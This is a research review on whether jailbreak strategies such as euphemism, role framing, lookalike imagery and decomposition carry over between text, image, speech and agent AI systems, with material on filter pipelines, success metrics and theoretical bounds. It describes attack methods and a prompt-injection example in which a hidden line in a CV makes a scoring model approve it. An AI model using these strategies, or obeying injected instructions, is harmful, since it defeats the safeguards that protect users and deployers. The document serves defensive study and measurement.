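# Do attack strategies transfer between text, image, audio and agent systems?

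## What it means for an attack strategy to transfer

AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safety rules forbid. The first widely used chatbots only read and wrote text, and many early jailbreaks relied on a few ideas, such as giving the forbidden thing an innocent name or putting the request in a story. Companies now also offer models that look at photographs, draw pictures, hold spoken conversations and operate other software. Whether the old ideas work on these systems matters as much for defence as for attack. A safeguard aimed at the idea could in principle protect all of them, but developers would have to rebuild a safeguard aimed at particular words to make it work on pictures, and again to make it work on sound.

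A *modality* is the form, such as text, image or audio, in which a model receives or produces content. Tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software (for example, to search a database or send an email), can be treated as another form of output. An *attack strategy* is the general idea behind an attack, as distinct from the particular wording, image or sound that carries it out. Researchers can test a strategy only through particular examples, such as prompts and recordings, and much of the difficulty lies in drawing conclusions about the strategy from the results.

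### The path of a request

A company can stop a request to a typical text chatbot at three points. First, an input filter checks the request. This filter is often a *guard model*, a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Next, the request goes to the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse some requests. Finally, an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, use the same division for models that take in speech. Few companies publish their exact arrangement. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, describe a longer pipeline for text and image generators, with a step that rewrites the request to fit the rules and a second check before generation, but they present it as their own hypothesis.

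The layers can also depend on each other, or on who is asking. Anthropic found that its separate input and output classifiers were weak against attacks that rely on a hidden link between question and answer, and replaced them with one classifier that reads the answer together with the question. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that it can refuse more broadly when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. An outsider who sees an attack fail often cannot tell which layer stopped it, or whether another account would have got the same result.

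*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the usual design of a multimodal model, in which a separate encoder turns each form of input into a list of numbers, a fusion step combines the lists, and the model produces its answer from the combination. A weakness may be in the image encoder alone, which often inherits flaws from earlier training on images only, or in the way the model combines image and text. An input filter that checks only the typed text misses the content of the image.

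Defenders of image generators can also use a filter to inspect the finished image, whatever prompt produced it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a language model that checks the request before it reaches the image generator, and a second model that reasons about both text and images and checks everything entering the generator, then the result.

What a filter can read in a speech system depends on the system's design. In a chained system, one program transcribes the user's words, a text model works out the answer, and a third program reads it aloud. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this design for running policy checks on the transcript before the text model responds. In a speech-to-speech system, a single model takes in sound and answers in sound. This doesn't require a transcript, though a company can make one for the filter. OpenAI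 did so for GPT-4o in 2024, running its text moderation classifier over transcriptions, as Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* reported. Such a filter checks only the words, while the model may also respond to accent, tone and background noise.

A spoken jailbreak that beats a chained system has beaten a text model reading a transcript, so its success shows little more than that the attack survived transcription. Feng and colleagues note that spoken versions of text jailbreaks have worked particularly well on systems that expose no transcription stage for inspection. OpenAI's more recent voice models fall between the two designs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), GPT-Live-1 listens and speaks continuously but hands harder work to another model, whose safety training governs that part of the answer. Automatic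 checks run during the call and can interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message or end the conversation. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index already lists newer versions of GPT-Live and ChatGPT Images, GPT-Live-1.1 and ChatGPT Images 2.6.

An *agent*, a system in which a model carries out a task through a series of tool calls, needs checks during the task as well as at the start and end. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets developers filter at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. An agent's own settings replace those of the underlying model, so if they include no control at the two tool points, nothing is scanned there. Microsoft's filters don't cover audio models such as Whisper. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that agent-level checks "don't run everywhere". In a chain of agents, the input check covers only the first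 agent, and the output check covers only the one that gives the final answer. Developers can attach a check to an individual tool or have the system pause until a person approves the action.

### Strategies, and the difference between a jailbreak and a prompt injection

Suppose a canteen's AI assistant has one rule, which is never to help anyone make or picture a chocolate cake. *Euphemism* replaces a forbidden term with an indirect or innocent-sounding one, so the user asks how to make "the brown birthday thing". *Role framing* places the forbidden request inside a fiction, a persona or a professional justification. For example, the user asks for a scene in which a grandmother teaches her grandson to bake the cake, with every step included. *Visual similarity* requests something that looks like the forbidden content but has a harmless description. If the user asks for a picture of a round,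 dark brown clay sculpture with candles on top, an image generator may well produce something that looks like a cake. *Decomposition* splits the task into parts that each look harmless, so the user asks about the batter on Monday, the oven on Tuesday and the icing on Wednesday.

The boundaries between strategies are loose, and published lists draw them differently. Mustafa and colleagues, for example, group look-alikes with misspellings and coded text. Distinguishing the clay from the "brown birthday thing" is still useful. The euphemism refers to the cake, while the words about clay accurately describe a different object, and the resemblance to the cake is in the picture. Visual similarity therefore has no obvious counterpart in a purely verbal exchange.

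In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a *prompt injection* someone else hides an instruction in material that a model reads, such as a web page, and the model obeys it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. An applicant hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. This is possible because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one stream of text and only predicts what comes next, with no built-in division between commands and data.

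NIST, the US standards agency, uses "prompt injection" more broadly. Its glossary entry covers any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, which includes some attacks by users themselves. NIST (2025) calls the hidden kind "indirect". The narrower sense is better for comparing strategies because the two problems call for different defences. A request to approve a CV breaks no safety rule, so even a model perfectly trained to refuse harmful requests would not refuse it.

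### Four findings that go by the name of transfer

The weakest form of transfer is *recurrence*, in which people find the same strategy separately in two modalities. For example, one team shows that euphemism gets past a chatbot and another shows that it gets past an image generator, each with prompts written for its own target. Establishing recurrence requires only that both results hold and that both attacks use the same strategy. Whether the strategies are the same is a matter of judgement. Mustafa and colleagues make a claim of this sort when they write that text and image attacks share principles but differ in execution. Recurrence gives a defender a reason to look for the strategy in a new kind of system, but no assurance that a defence that works in one system will work in another.

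*Content transfer* means that an attack made in one modality still works when someone presents the same content in another. To test this, a researcher takes a text jailbreak that works, has a synthetic voice read out the same words, and counts the successes. The cleanest test uses an *omni-model*, a single model trained to handle text, audio and usually images, because comparing a text model with a different speech model changes both the modality and the model. The test also needs a control in which the voice reads out the harmful requests without the attack. When Feng and colleagues did this with 100 requests, ten open-source audio models gave unsafe answers to 7.1% of them on average. Without this control, an experimenter may credit the strategy with successes that the plain requests would have had anyway.

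*Artefact transfer* means that an adversarial text, image or sound works on a model it was not made for. Researchers test for it by trying the unchanged artefact on a model that played no part in its making. NIST uses "transferable" in this sense and reserves "universal" for an attack that works across many different requests. Neither property implies transfer from one modality to another.

The defensive counterpart is *refusal transfer*, where a model that refuses a request in one modality also refuses it in another. Testing for it would mean taking forbidden requests that a model refuses in text, speaking them to the same model, and counting how many it still refuses. OpenAI ran a similar test on GPT-Live-1. It wrote prompts based on its safety policies, converted them to speech, and concluded from the good results that safety training "is transferring" for clear, deliberately constructed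 risks, though it added that this might not hold for real conversations. But OpenAI compared the scores with those of its older voice models rather than with scores for the same requests in text. The results therefore show that the new model refuses well in speech, but not how much of that carried over from text.

### What counts as success

The *attack success rate* is the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden result, as judged by a stated test. An attack that succeeds on 30 of 50 requests has a rate of 60%. The rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets per request and, to a surprising degree, on which test is used.

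The crudest test is keyword matching, which counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks, each with the same 50 requests, on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, small models that much stronger ones have since overtaken. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Keyword matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%) for this attack, while a language model using stricter criteria counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted these replies as successes because they contained no refusal, even though they didn't answer the request.

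The stricter criteria come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The *StrongREJECT score* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how specifically and convincingly an answer complies with a forbidden request. A judge model first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

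$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 has rescaled values of 0.75 and 0.5 and scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does willing nonsense. To turn scores into a success rate, a researcher picks a threshold; Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5.

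Souly and colleagues checked their measure, StrongREJECT, against human ratings of 1,361 answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and a model without safety training, all now long out of date. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated success by 0.48 on average and StrongREJECT by 0.01. Keyword matching also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. They found that this is partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so it complies but its answers are of little use.

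Better judges still disagree about whether an attack succeeded. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a purpose-trained classifier marked none of 150 cases of a science-fiction framing attack as successful, while the judge with StrongREJECT criteria marked 56. A study of role framing could reach opposite conclusions depending on which judge it used, and without human labels for those answers, there is no way to tell which judge was more accurate.

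Image generators can also give an empty answer, by drawing a harmless picture in response to an attack. On prompts that OpenAI designed to produce forbidden pictures, the larger Images 2.5 model did this 77.0% of the time. Scoring every delivered picture as a successful attack would therefore greatly overstate how often the attacks work.

A system can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so studies of defences need the *benign refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that a system wrongly refuses. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the ten audio models refused 17.1% of harmless spoken requests before anyone added a defence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) shows the trade-off in tests of an image generator that newer ones have since replaced. With filters alone, the system avoided forbidden output in 95.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9%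 of permitted requests. When the chat model could refuse as well, these figures rose to 97.1% and 14.4%. The requests came from people trying to break the system, so ordinary users would presumably have met fewer refusals. The 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's paper on its text filters, is a share of all real traffic, so it isn't comparable with the rates from the other two studies.

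### Why two averages do not settle the matter

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the quantities must be meaningful to compare, and the tests must measure them. Suppose a study meets both conditions and tries one attack on 100 forbidden requests. The attack succeeds on 80 requests in text and on 60 when a voice reads out the same words. Even then, the two rates do not show that three quarters of the vulnerability carried over to speech.

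There are 140 successes across only 100 requests, so at least 40 requests succeeded both ways. At most 60 did, because speech had only 60 successes. The two averages are consistent with any number from 40 to 60.

| | Smallest overlap | No relationship | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in both | 40 | 48 | 60 |
| Succeeds in text only | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| Succeeds in speech only | 20 | 12 | 0 |
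| Fails in both | 0 | 8 | 20 |

With the largest overlap, the spoken attack works only on requests where the written one also worked, so it looks like a weaker version of the same attack. With an overlap of 48, it works on 60% of the requests that succeeded in text and 60% of those that failed, so the text result doesn't help predict the spoken one. With the smallest overlap, it works on half of the text successes and all of the text failures, which makes it hard to argue that the two attacks exploit the same weakness.

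Even an overlap of 60 would need careful interpretation. Some requests are easy to get past a model by any method and will succeed in both modalities, which is another reason to try the plain requests too. Models also vary from one run to the next, so a repeat of the text attack would not succeed on exactly the same 80 requests. The overlap between two text runs shows how much agreement one could hope for between text and speech.

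Published results seldom allow this kind of check. OpenAI ran the same fixed set of prompts through Images 2.5 and its predecessor and compared the results with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the two systems' outcomes differed. The larger new model let through a forbidden picture for 1.09% of the prompts and the old one for 1.64%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The card reports the rates but not the overlap, so readers cannot tell whether the prompts that got past the new model had also got past the old one.

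## Surveys of strategies in each modality

Recurrence is the weakest form of transfer. It is also the easiest to look for, because researchers have already sorted hundreds of published attacks into categories. If surveys of text, image and speech models and of agents all describe role framing, then it has worked on at least one system of each type. The table shows where surveys and published taxonomies record each of the four strategies.

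| Strategy | Text | Image input | Image generation | Speech | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euphemism | Documented | Partly documented | Documented | Partly documented | Partly documented |
| Role framing | Documented | Partly documented | Documented | Documented | Partly documented |
| Visual similarity | Partly documented | Partly documented | Documented | Not found | Not found |
| Decomposition | Documented | Documented | Documented | Partly documented | Documented |

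"Image input" refers to models that accept pictures, and "image generation" to models that generate them. "Partly documented" means that the surveys describe only a closely related strategy, or mention the strategy itself only in general terms. Surveys seldom use these four labels, so the entries involve judgement, and a reader with stricter definitions would mark fewer of them "documented".

### Euphemism

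Surveys of text attacks describe euphemism under several names. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) mentions puns, metaphors and implicit expressions that avoid naming a sensitive subject. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes synonyms among the ways attackers rewrite a forbidden request. For image generators, Mustafa and colleagues describe an attack in which GPT-3.5, an older text model, suggested euphemisms to use in image prompts.

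There is less evidence for other systems. Attackers of models that accept images often move the forbidden words from the typed question into the image, so that the question can refer to the thing without naming it. This resembles euphemism, but the model can still read the forbidden words in the image. For speech, Mao and colleagues describe a framework that applies four ways of concealing harmful content to text, images and audio. One of them replaces parts of the request, but the survey does not specify whether the audio replacements were euphemisms.

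For agents, the most recent survey is *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 116 jailbreaks. It sorts those that need no inside access to the model by the part of the agent they attack: the user's prompt, planning, tools, memory, or communication with other agents. "Semantic concealment" appears only under the user's prompt. Its examples disguise words or turn the request into a programming task, but none gives the forbidden thing an innocent name.

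### Role framing

Role framing is easier to find. Chen and colleagues describe role-play templates and nested fictional worlds, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which tried to reconcile earlier classifications of text jailbreaks, lists impersonation among its seven families. In speech, Mao and colleagues report that fictional storytelling made GPT-4o, since replaced, more likely to answer spoken requests in six restricted areas. For image input, Jain and colleagues describe attacks that use pictures to give a forbidden request a realistic setting. This is close to role framing, although the survey mentions no persona or professional excuse. Mia and colleagues name role-play as a general jailbreak technique but do not describe it in any of their attacks on an agent's planning, tools or memory.

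Image generators are a harder case, and the difficulty comes from the labels. Mustafa and colleagues divide attacks on text models into five categories:

- fictional role-play;
- expert impersonation;
- encoding or obfuscation;
- gradual escalation over several turns;
- implication, where the harmful meaning emerges only when the model puts several sentences together.

For image generators, they list only two strategies, obfuscation and gradual escalation. They keep two lists because they think the principles are shared but the execution differs.

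The same paper's case studies include image-generator prompts that present forbidden content as art or as educational material. Both give the request a respectable justification, so both count as role framing under the definition used here. The paper files them under obfuscation, which makes role framing appear from its lists not to work on image generators. Nine months later the same team published a taxonomy for image generators only, in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It has five categories, including artistic and educational framing, and omits gradual escalation. The case studies contain the same five attacks as before, and the number of categories rose from two to five because the researchers changed how they labelled them.

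Mustafa and colleagues also say that expert impersonation had largely stopped working on text models by July 2025, with recent versions of most models refusing outright. They base this on examples they tried and give no success rate. However, they also tested a request that combined a professional justification with a fictional one, which they class as partly expert impersonation and partly fictional role-play. It succeeded on all 15 forbidden tasks with Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, on 10 with ChatGPT 4o and Qwen3-235B-A22B, on 4 with Mistral, on 3 with Gemini and on none with Claude Sonnet 4. Expert impersonation combined with fiction therefore still worked on several models that were current at the time, though newer models have since replaced them.

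More recent evidence points the same way for open-weight models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve attacks on eight open-weight text models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo. One attack was excluded because of a problem with the automated judging. Among the other eleven attacks, role-play and template attacks were some of the most effective. The paper puts these two types in one category and keeps the individual attacks secret, so outsiders can't tell how much role-play contributed or whether any attack impersonated an expert. It also tested no closed commercial models. The 2025 remark may therefore be right about simple claims of expertise made to the leading companies' models, while role framing more broadly remains a problem.

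### The four layers of speech

Feng and colleagues sort attacks on speech models by where they interfere with the path from sound to answer. Attacks on the *semantic* layer change the words. The speaker may read out a text jailbreak, put the request in a story or role-play, or hide it among harmless material. Attacks on the *acoustic* layer change the speaker's apparent accent, emotion, age, gender or style. Attacks on the *signal* layer alter the sound wave, either with noise that a program has tuned against a particular model or with ordinary processing such as reverberation. Attacks on the *embedding* layer manipulate the model's internal representation of the sound.

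Only the semantic layer has a direct equivalent in text, and Feng and colleagues call it the closest to text jailbreaks. A story about a grandmother baking a chocolate cake is still a story when transcribed, and it could still work on a text model. If someone asks for the cake recipe in an unusual accent, or with added noise or reverberation, the transcript contains only the plain request, which a text model that refuses cake recipes would refuse.

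One exception is a change of language, which Feng and colleagues put in the acoustic layer, although translating a request also changes the transcript and attackers of text models use translation too. Tuned noise also loosely resembles the strings of odd characters that programs find using a text model's gradients, which show how each small change to the input affects the output. Both attacks are found by a similar search method, but that method is unrelated to euphemism, role framing or the other two strategies.

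In tests by Feng and colleagues, the acoustic attack, which has no direct text equivalent, succeeded more often than any of the semantic attacks, though it had up to 20 tries at each request. A check of a speech model that covered only strategies known from text would have missed this attack.

How a survey defines an attack can also decide what it finds. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, define a jailbreak as a recording $x^*$ made from an original recording $x$ such that

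$$\|x^* - x\| \le \epsilon$$

where the left-hand side measures how far apart the two recordings are and $\epsilon$ is a limit on the change, which an attacker wants to keep hard to hear. Adding faint noise to a request satisfies this easily. Replacing "chocolate cake" with "the brown birthday thing" produces a very different sound wave, and putting the request in a two-minute story produces a longer recording altogether. A survey that applied the definition strictly would find no euphemism or role framing in speech, however often people used them.

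### What "visual similarity" refers to

In the table, visual similarity has the narrow meaning given earlier, as with the clay sculpture that resembles a cake. Both papers by Mustafa and colleagues document it for image generators. The text and image-input entries read "partly documented" because surveys of those modalities describe two other techniques that involve appearance and that people easily group with visual similarity.

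One technique is to draw words as pictures. Chen and colleagues describe an attack on text models that arranges keyboard characters into a picture of a sensitive word, and Mao and colleagues describe attacks that show models with image input a picture of written instructions. The picture contains the forbidden word itself, in a form that the model can read but its safety measures may overlook. Another technique is to spell a word with characters that resemble the usual ones, so that a person or a model still recognises it but a filter looking for the exact spelling does not. Mustafa and colleagues classify this as obfuscation, along with lookalike objects.

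These are better treated as three strategies, because a defence against one would do little against the others. A filter that converts unusual characters to ordinary ones before checking a prompt would not catch a clay cake, whose description has no unusual characters, and neither would reading the text in an uploaded picture. To catch the clay cake, a system has to look at the finished image or anticipate what the description will produce. Attacks that use pictures also vary in other ways, and *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) describes them by four properties.

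Even the narrow meaning can be hard to tell from euphemism. Both papers by Mustafa's team describe the same earlier attack on image generators, which swaps unsafe words for "perceptually similar" ones. In 2025 Mustafa and colleagues called the new words "semantically different" from the old, which would make the attack a case of visual similarity. In 2026 they wrote that the new words "remain semantically aligned" with the forbidden concepts, which sounds more like euphemism.

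For speech that a model hears, the nearest counterpart would be a harmless word that sounds like a forbidden one, which corresponds to lookalike characters. Speech that a model produces offers a closer parallel to the clay cake. If a company forbids its model to imitate a particular singer, a user might describe a voice in neutral terms and get one that sounds just like the singer's. Either strategy could work in principle, but the taxonomy by Feng and colleagues has no category for sound-alikes.

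It is hard to say what the counterpart of a lookalike would be for agents. A convincing clay cake defeats the purpose of a rule against picturing a cake, because that rule is about appearance, whereas a rule against ordering a cake is about what happens in the world. If the canteen's agent orders a clay model, no cake arrives and the rule holds. If it orders a real cake under another name, the user has used euphemism. A misleading picture can fool an agent that looks at screenshots, but that weakness is already listed under image input. The attacks that Mia and colleagues describe include no lookalikes, and this may be one "not found" that reflects the nature of the system and not just a lack of research.

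### Decomposition

Decomposition has the most complete row in the table. For text, Chen and colleagues describe attacks that split a forbidden request into pieces that the model reassembles, and Mao and colleagues describe chains of questions that move from a harmless topic to a forbidden one. For image input, Jain and colleagues report attacks that break up a request and surround it with distracting pictures, and others that spread harmful cues across video frames. For image generation, Mustafa and colleagues describe a series of edits that gradually turn a harmless picture into a forbidden one.

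Agents seem particularly exposed because they are built to divide tasks into steps. Mia and colleagues list attacks that exploit the agent's planning, and one that builds a chain of tool calls. They add that researchers have tested the tool-call attack on only a limited range of agents and tools.

Speech has attacks that resemble decomposition, but none that quite qualify if each part has to look harmless. Feng and colleagues describe attacks that hide a complete forbidden request among harmless ones instead of splitting it up. They also describe a spoken version of gradual escalation, in which the later questions may be openly forbidden. Nothing about speech seems to prevent real decomposition, since a user could ask about the batter, the oven and the icing aloud as easily as in writing.

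The label covers different situations, depending on who or what combines the parts. When a text model reassembles a split request, the whole request exists in one conversation, where a filter could in principle find it. When a picture is edited, the parts accumulate in the image, so a check on the final version might catch them. If the user collects three innocent answers on different days and combines them at home, there may be nothing forbidden for a filter to detect. With an agent, the parts may combine only in its effects on other software, after the early steps have already happened.

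### What surveys cannot show

Many entries in the table are related because researchers borrow ideas. Feng and colleagues describe one team that adapted two well-known text attacks to speech, and several benchmarks that use a synthetic voice to read existing text jailbreaks aloud. A borrowed attack that works is evidence that the strategy works on the new system, but it is weaker evidence of a naturally shared weakness than two independent discoveries would be. Borrowing also means that the surveys give the best coverage to strategies people first devised for text.

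Sometimes the same research appears in two columns. Chen and colleagues list the attack that draws words with keyboard characters among attacks on text models, while Mia and colleagues list it among attacks on the user's prompt to an agent. Headings can also mislead. Mao and colleagues include a system called Atlas in their section on agents, but Atlas uses agents to attack an image generator. They put another attack on image generators under multimodal models, alongside attacks on models that take images as input, and Chen and colleagues also mix the two. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists role-play and nested scenarios for text but sorts attacks on multimodal systems and agents by the channel they come through, such as tools or memory, so it doesn't show whether role framing works on agents.

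A shared label is also little help in explaining why an attack works. Zhou, Sun and Meng argue that text taxonomies classify how attackers manipulate a prompt and neglect the underlying mechanism. The problem is greater across modalities. A fictional story may succeed in speech because the same language model answers both typed and spoken requests. If so, the text and speech entries for role framing describe one weakness. An educational pretext given to an image generator may instead get past a prompt filter, and the component that generates the image may never have had any safety training. The surveys classify both attacks as framing and record that they worked.

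The gaps in the table are also hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues tabulated experiments from 65 studies, of which 58 involved images or video and only 9 involved audio, and they left out papers that had not passed peer review. Surveys of published papers may also miss what skilled attackers do in practice. For example, most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) came from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards.

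Failed attempts are the largest gap, because researchers rarely publish them. The closest thing to a record is from Maple and colleagues, who rebuilt published text attacks for their benchmark and in some cases could not reproduce the reported success rates. They suggest that the original studies used looser definitions of success, that newer models resist some old attacks, and that attacks tuned to one model do not always work on others. These were all text attacks retested on text models. Benchmarks that have text jailbreaks read aloud do test whether attacks transfer to speech, but only the attacks their makers chose to include. If a team tried euphemism on a speech model and failed, it might well have published nothing, and the table would look the same as if no one had tried.

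## Theories of why attacks should or should not transfer

Gaps in the published research would matter less if a good theory could predict the results in untested cases. Researchers have proposed several explanations of why jailbreaks work, mostly with text models in mind, and each has implications for whether an attack should still work in another modality.

### Safety training that covers too little

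*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the oldest of these explanations. A language model first learns many languages, formats and codes from a huge and varied body of text, but its later safety training uses much less data. The model can therefore understand kinds of request that it has never learned to refuse, which the paper calls *mismatched generalization*. For example, Claude v1.3 refused a request in plain English but answered it when the researchers used a standard encoding to turn it into a string of letters and digits. In tests on GPT-4, encoding the question mattered more than asking for an encoded answer, which fits the idea that the unfamiliar input was the main problem.

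They describe a second cause, *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to follow instructions, continue text plausibly and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. Attacks based on these two causes drew on-topic answers from GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 for all 32 requests adapted from the companies' safety tests. Newer models replaced both long ago, and the researchers did not grade the quality of the answers.

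The distinction matters because the four strategies don't all have the same cause. Wei and colleagues attribute a famous persona jailbreak to competing objectives, since the persona comes with many detailed instructions to follow. They attribute two other techniques to mismatched generalization: replacing sensitive words with synonyms, and splitting those words into pieces, which resembles decomposition on a smaller scale. Visual similarity fits neither cause neatly. For example, a request for a clay sculpture with candles on top is not unfamiliar, so mismatched generalization doesn't readily explain it.

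If a developer adds speech to a text model but does nearly all the safety training in text, the mismatch account predicts that plain spoken requests should get through without any strategy, and that training on spoken examples should shrink the problem. The competing-objectives account predicts that role framing should work in speech because the same model faces the same conflict, and that a few more spoken refusals would not remove that conflict. The mismatch account also covers output formats. Wei and colleagues list unusual ones, such as structured data, among the things that safety training may have missed, and agents usually write their tool calls in similar formats.

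*From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) later applied both ideas to models that handle several modalities, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists individually. Companies rarely publish their safety training data, so outsiders tend to infer what it lacked from the attacks that worked, and almost any success can be explained that way afterwards. The account is more useful as advice than as an explanation. Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that a larger model may be harder to protect because it can interpret more kinds of input. The same advice applies to a prompt filter that can interpret less than the image generator it protects.

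### Shared representations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer turns it into new lists of numbers, which are the model's internal *representation* of the prompt. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025; also titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*) argues that jailbreaks exploit flaws in these representations and therefore transfer between models that represent prompts in similar ways.

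One study tested 20 open-weight text models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on the same 10,329 adversarial prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 forbidden requests. It measured how similar two models were by running 10,000 harmless prompts through both and checking whether the models agreed on which prompts were close neighbours. For each of the 380 ordered pairs, it also measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Very similar models never showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar models showed strong transfer. Similarity therefore seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

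Angell and colleagues also trained three models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family. The representations of each pair became more alike, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. The researchers conclude that gaps in safety training cannot fully explain transfer. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite separate the effect of similar representations from that of shared gaps in safety training. Imitation changes more than representations, and models that represent prompts alike may also have learned to refuse similar things. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports a related result for models fine-tuned from Llama 2-7B, now a very old model. Classifiers using the original model's representations predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version that was not in their training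 data.

The theories so far concern artefact transfer between text models. Transfer also depends on what the attacker changes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on the input, which is the same for every model, from attacks on the representation, which differs from model to model. Suppose one network turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and produces the output $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to $x$ affects them equally. Adding $r$ to the representation, however, changes the first output by $w \cdot r$ and the second by $w \cdot Qr$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first network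 is as likely to move the second network's output in the opposite direction as in the intended one. The average size of its effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its effect on the first, or 2.5% with 1,000 dimensions.

Gupta and colleagues use this to explain why images optimized against one model rarely work on another. In the models they studied, a model-specific adapter converts the image into an internal representation, so optimizing the image is much like altering that representation directly. They acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and they did not test audio. If the argument extends to speech, a spoken story should transfer between models better than optimized noise.

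Angell and colleagues also appeal to the hypothesis that models trained on different data and modalities are converging on similar representations, which would make transfer easier as models improve. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It compared language models with a separately trained audio model and found that stronger language models were no more closely aligned with the audio model than weaker ones, although the short captions in the data may have hidden a trend. Omni-models differ because their developers deliberately train them to represent speech and text in similar ways.

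### A bound for spoken attacks

*The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns this last point into a theorem. An omni-model understands speech well if a spoken sentence and its written version produce nearly the same internal state. In such a model, a jailbreak read aloud should produce nearly the same state as the typed one, and so a similar answer.

To say how near is near enough, Chen and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $P$ gives the probability of each internal state $z$ for spoken prompts and $Q$ gives it for typed ones, then

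$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z)\,\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

(For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum.) The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose the canteen's assistant has only two possible states, A and B. Typed prompts lead to A and B equally often, while spoken prompts lead to A 60% of the time and B 40%. The divergence is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.5)$, or about 0.02.

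The derivation begins with the chance $f(z)$ that the model gives an unsafe answer from state $z$. The same layers produce the answer however the prompt arrived, so $f$ is the same function for speech and text. The overall probability of an unsafe answer is the average of $f$ over the states that each modality produces:

$$p_{\text{speech}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[f(z)], \qquad p_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[f(z)]$$

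These averages differ most if $f$ is 1 for every state that is more common in speech and 0 for every other state. The difference then equals the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one set of states. Since $f$ always lies between 0 and 1, no other $f$ can produce a bigger difference:

$$|p_{\text{speech}} - p_{\text{text}}| \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

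Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. So if the divergence is at most $d$,

$$|p_{\text{speech}} - p_{\text{text}}| \le \sqrt{d/2}$$

In the canteen example, the bound is $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.10$. If the assistant always gives out the cake recipe in state A and never in state B, it gives it out for 60% of spoken prompts and 50% of typed ones. The difference is exactly 0.10, so the bound can be almost exact.

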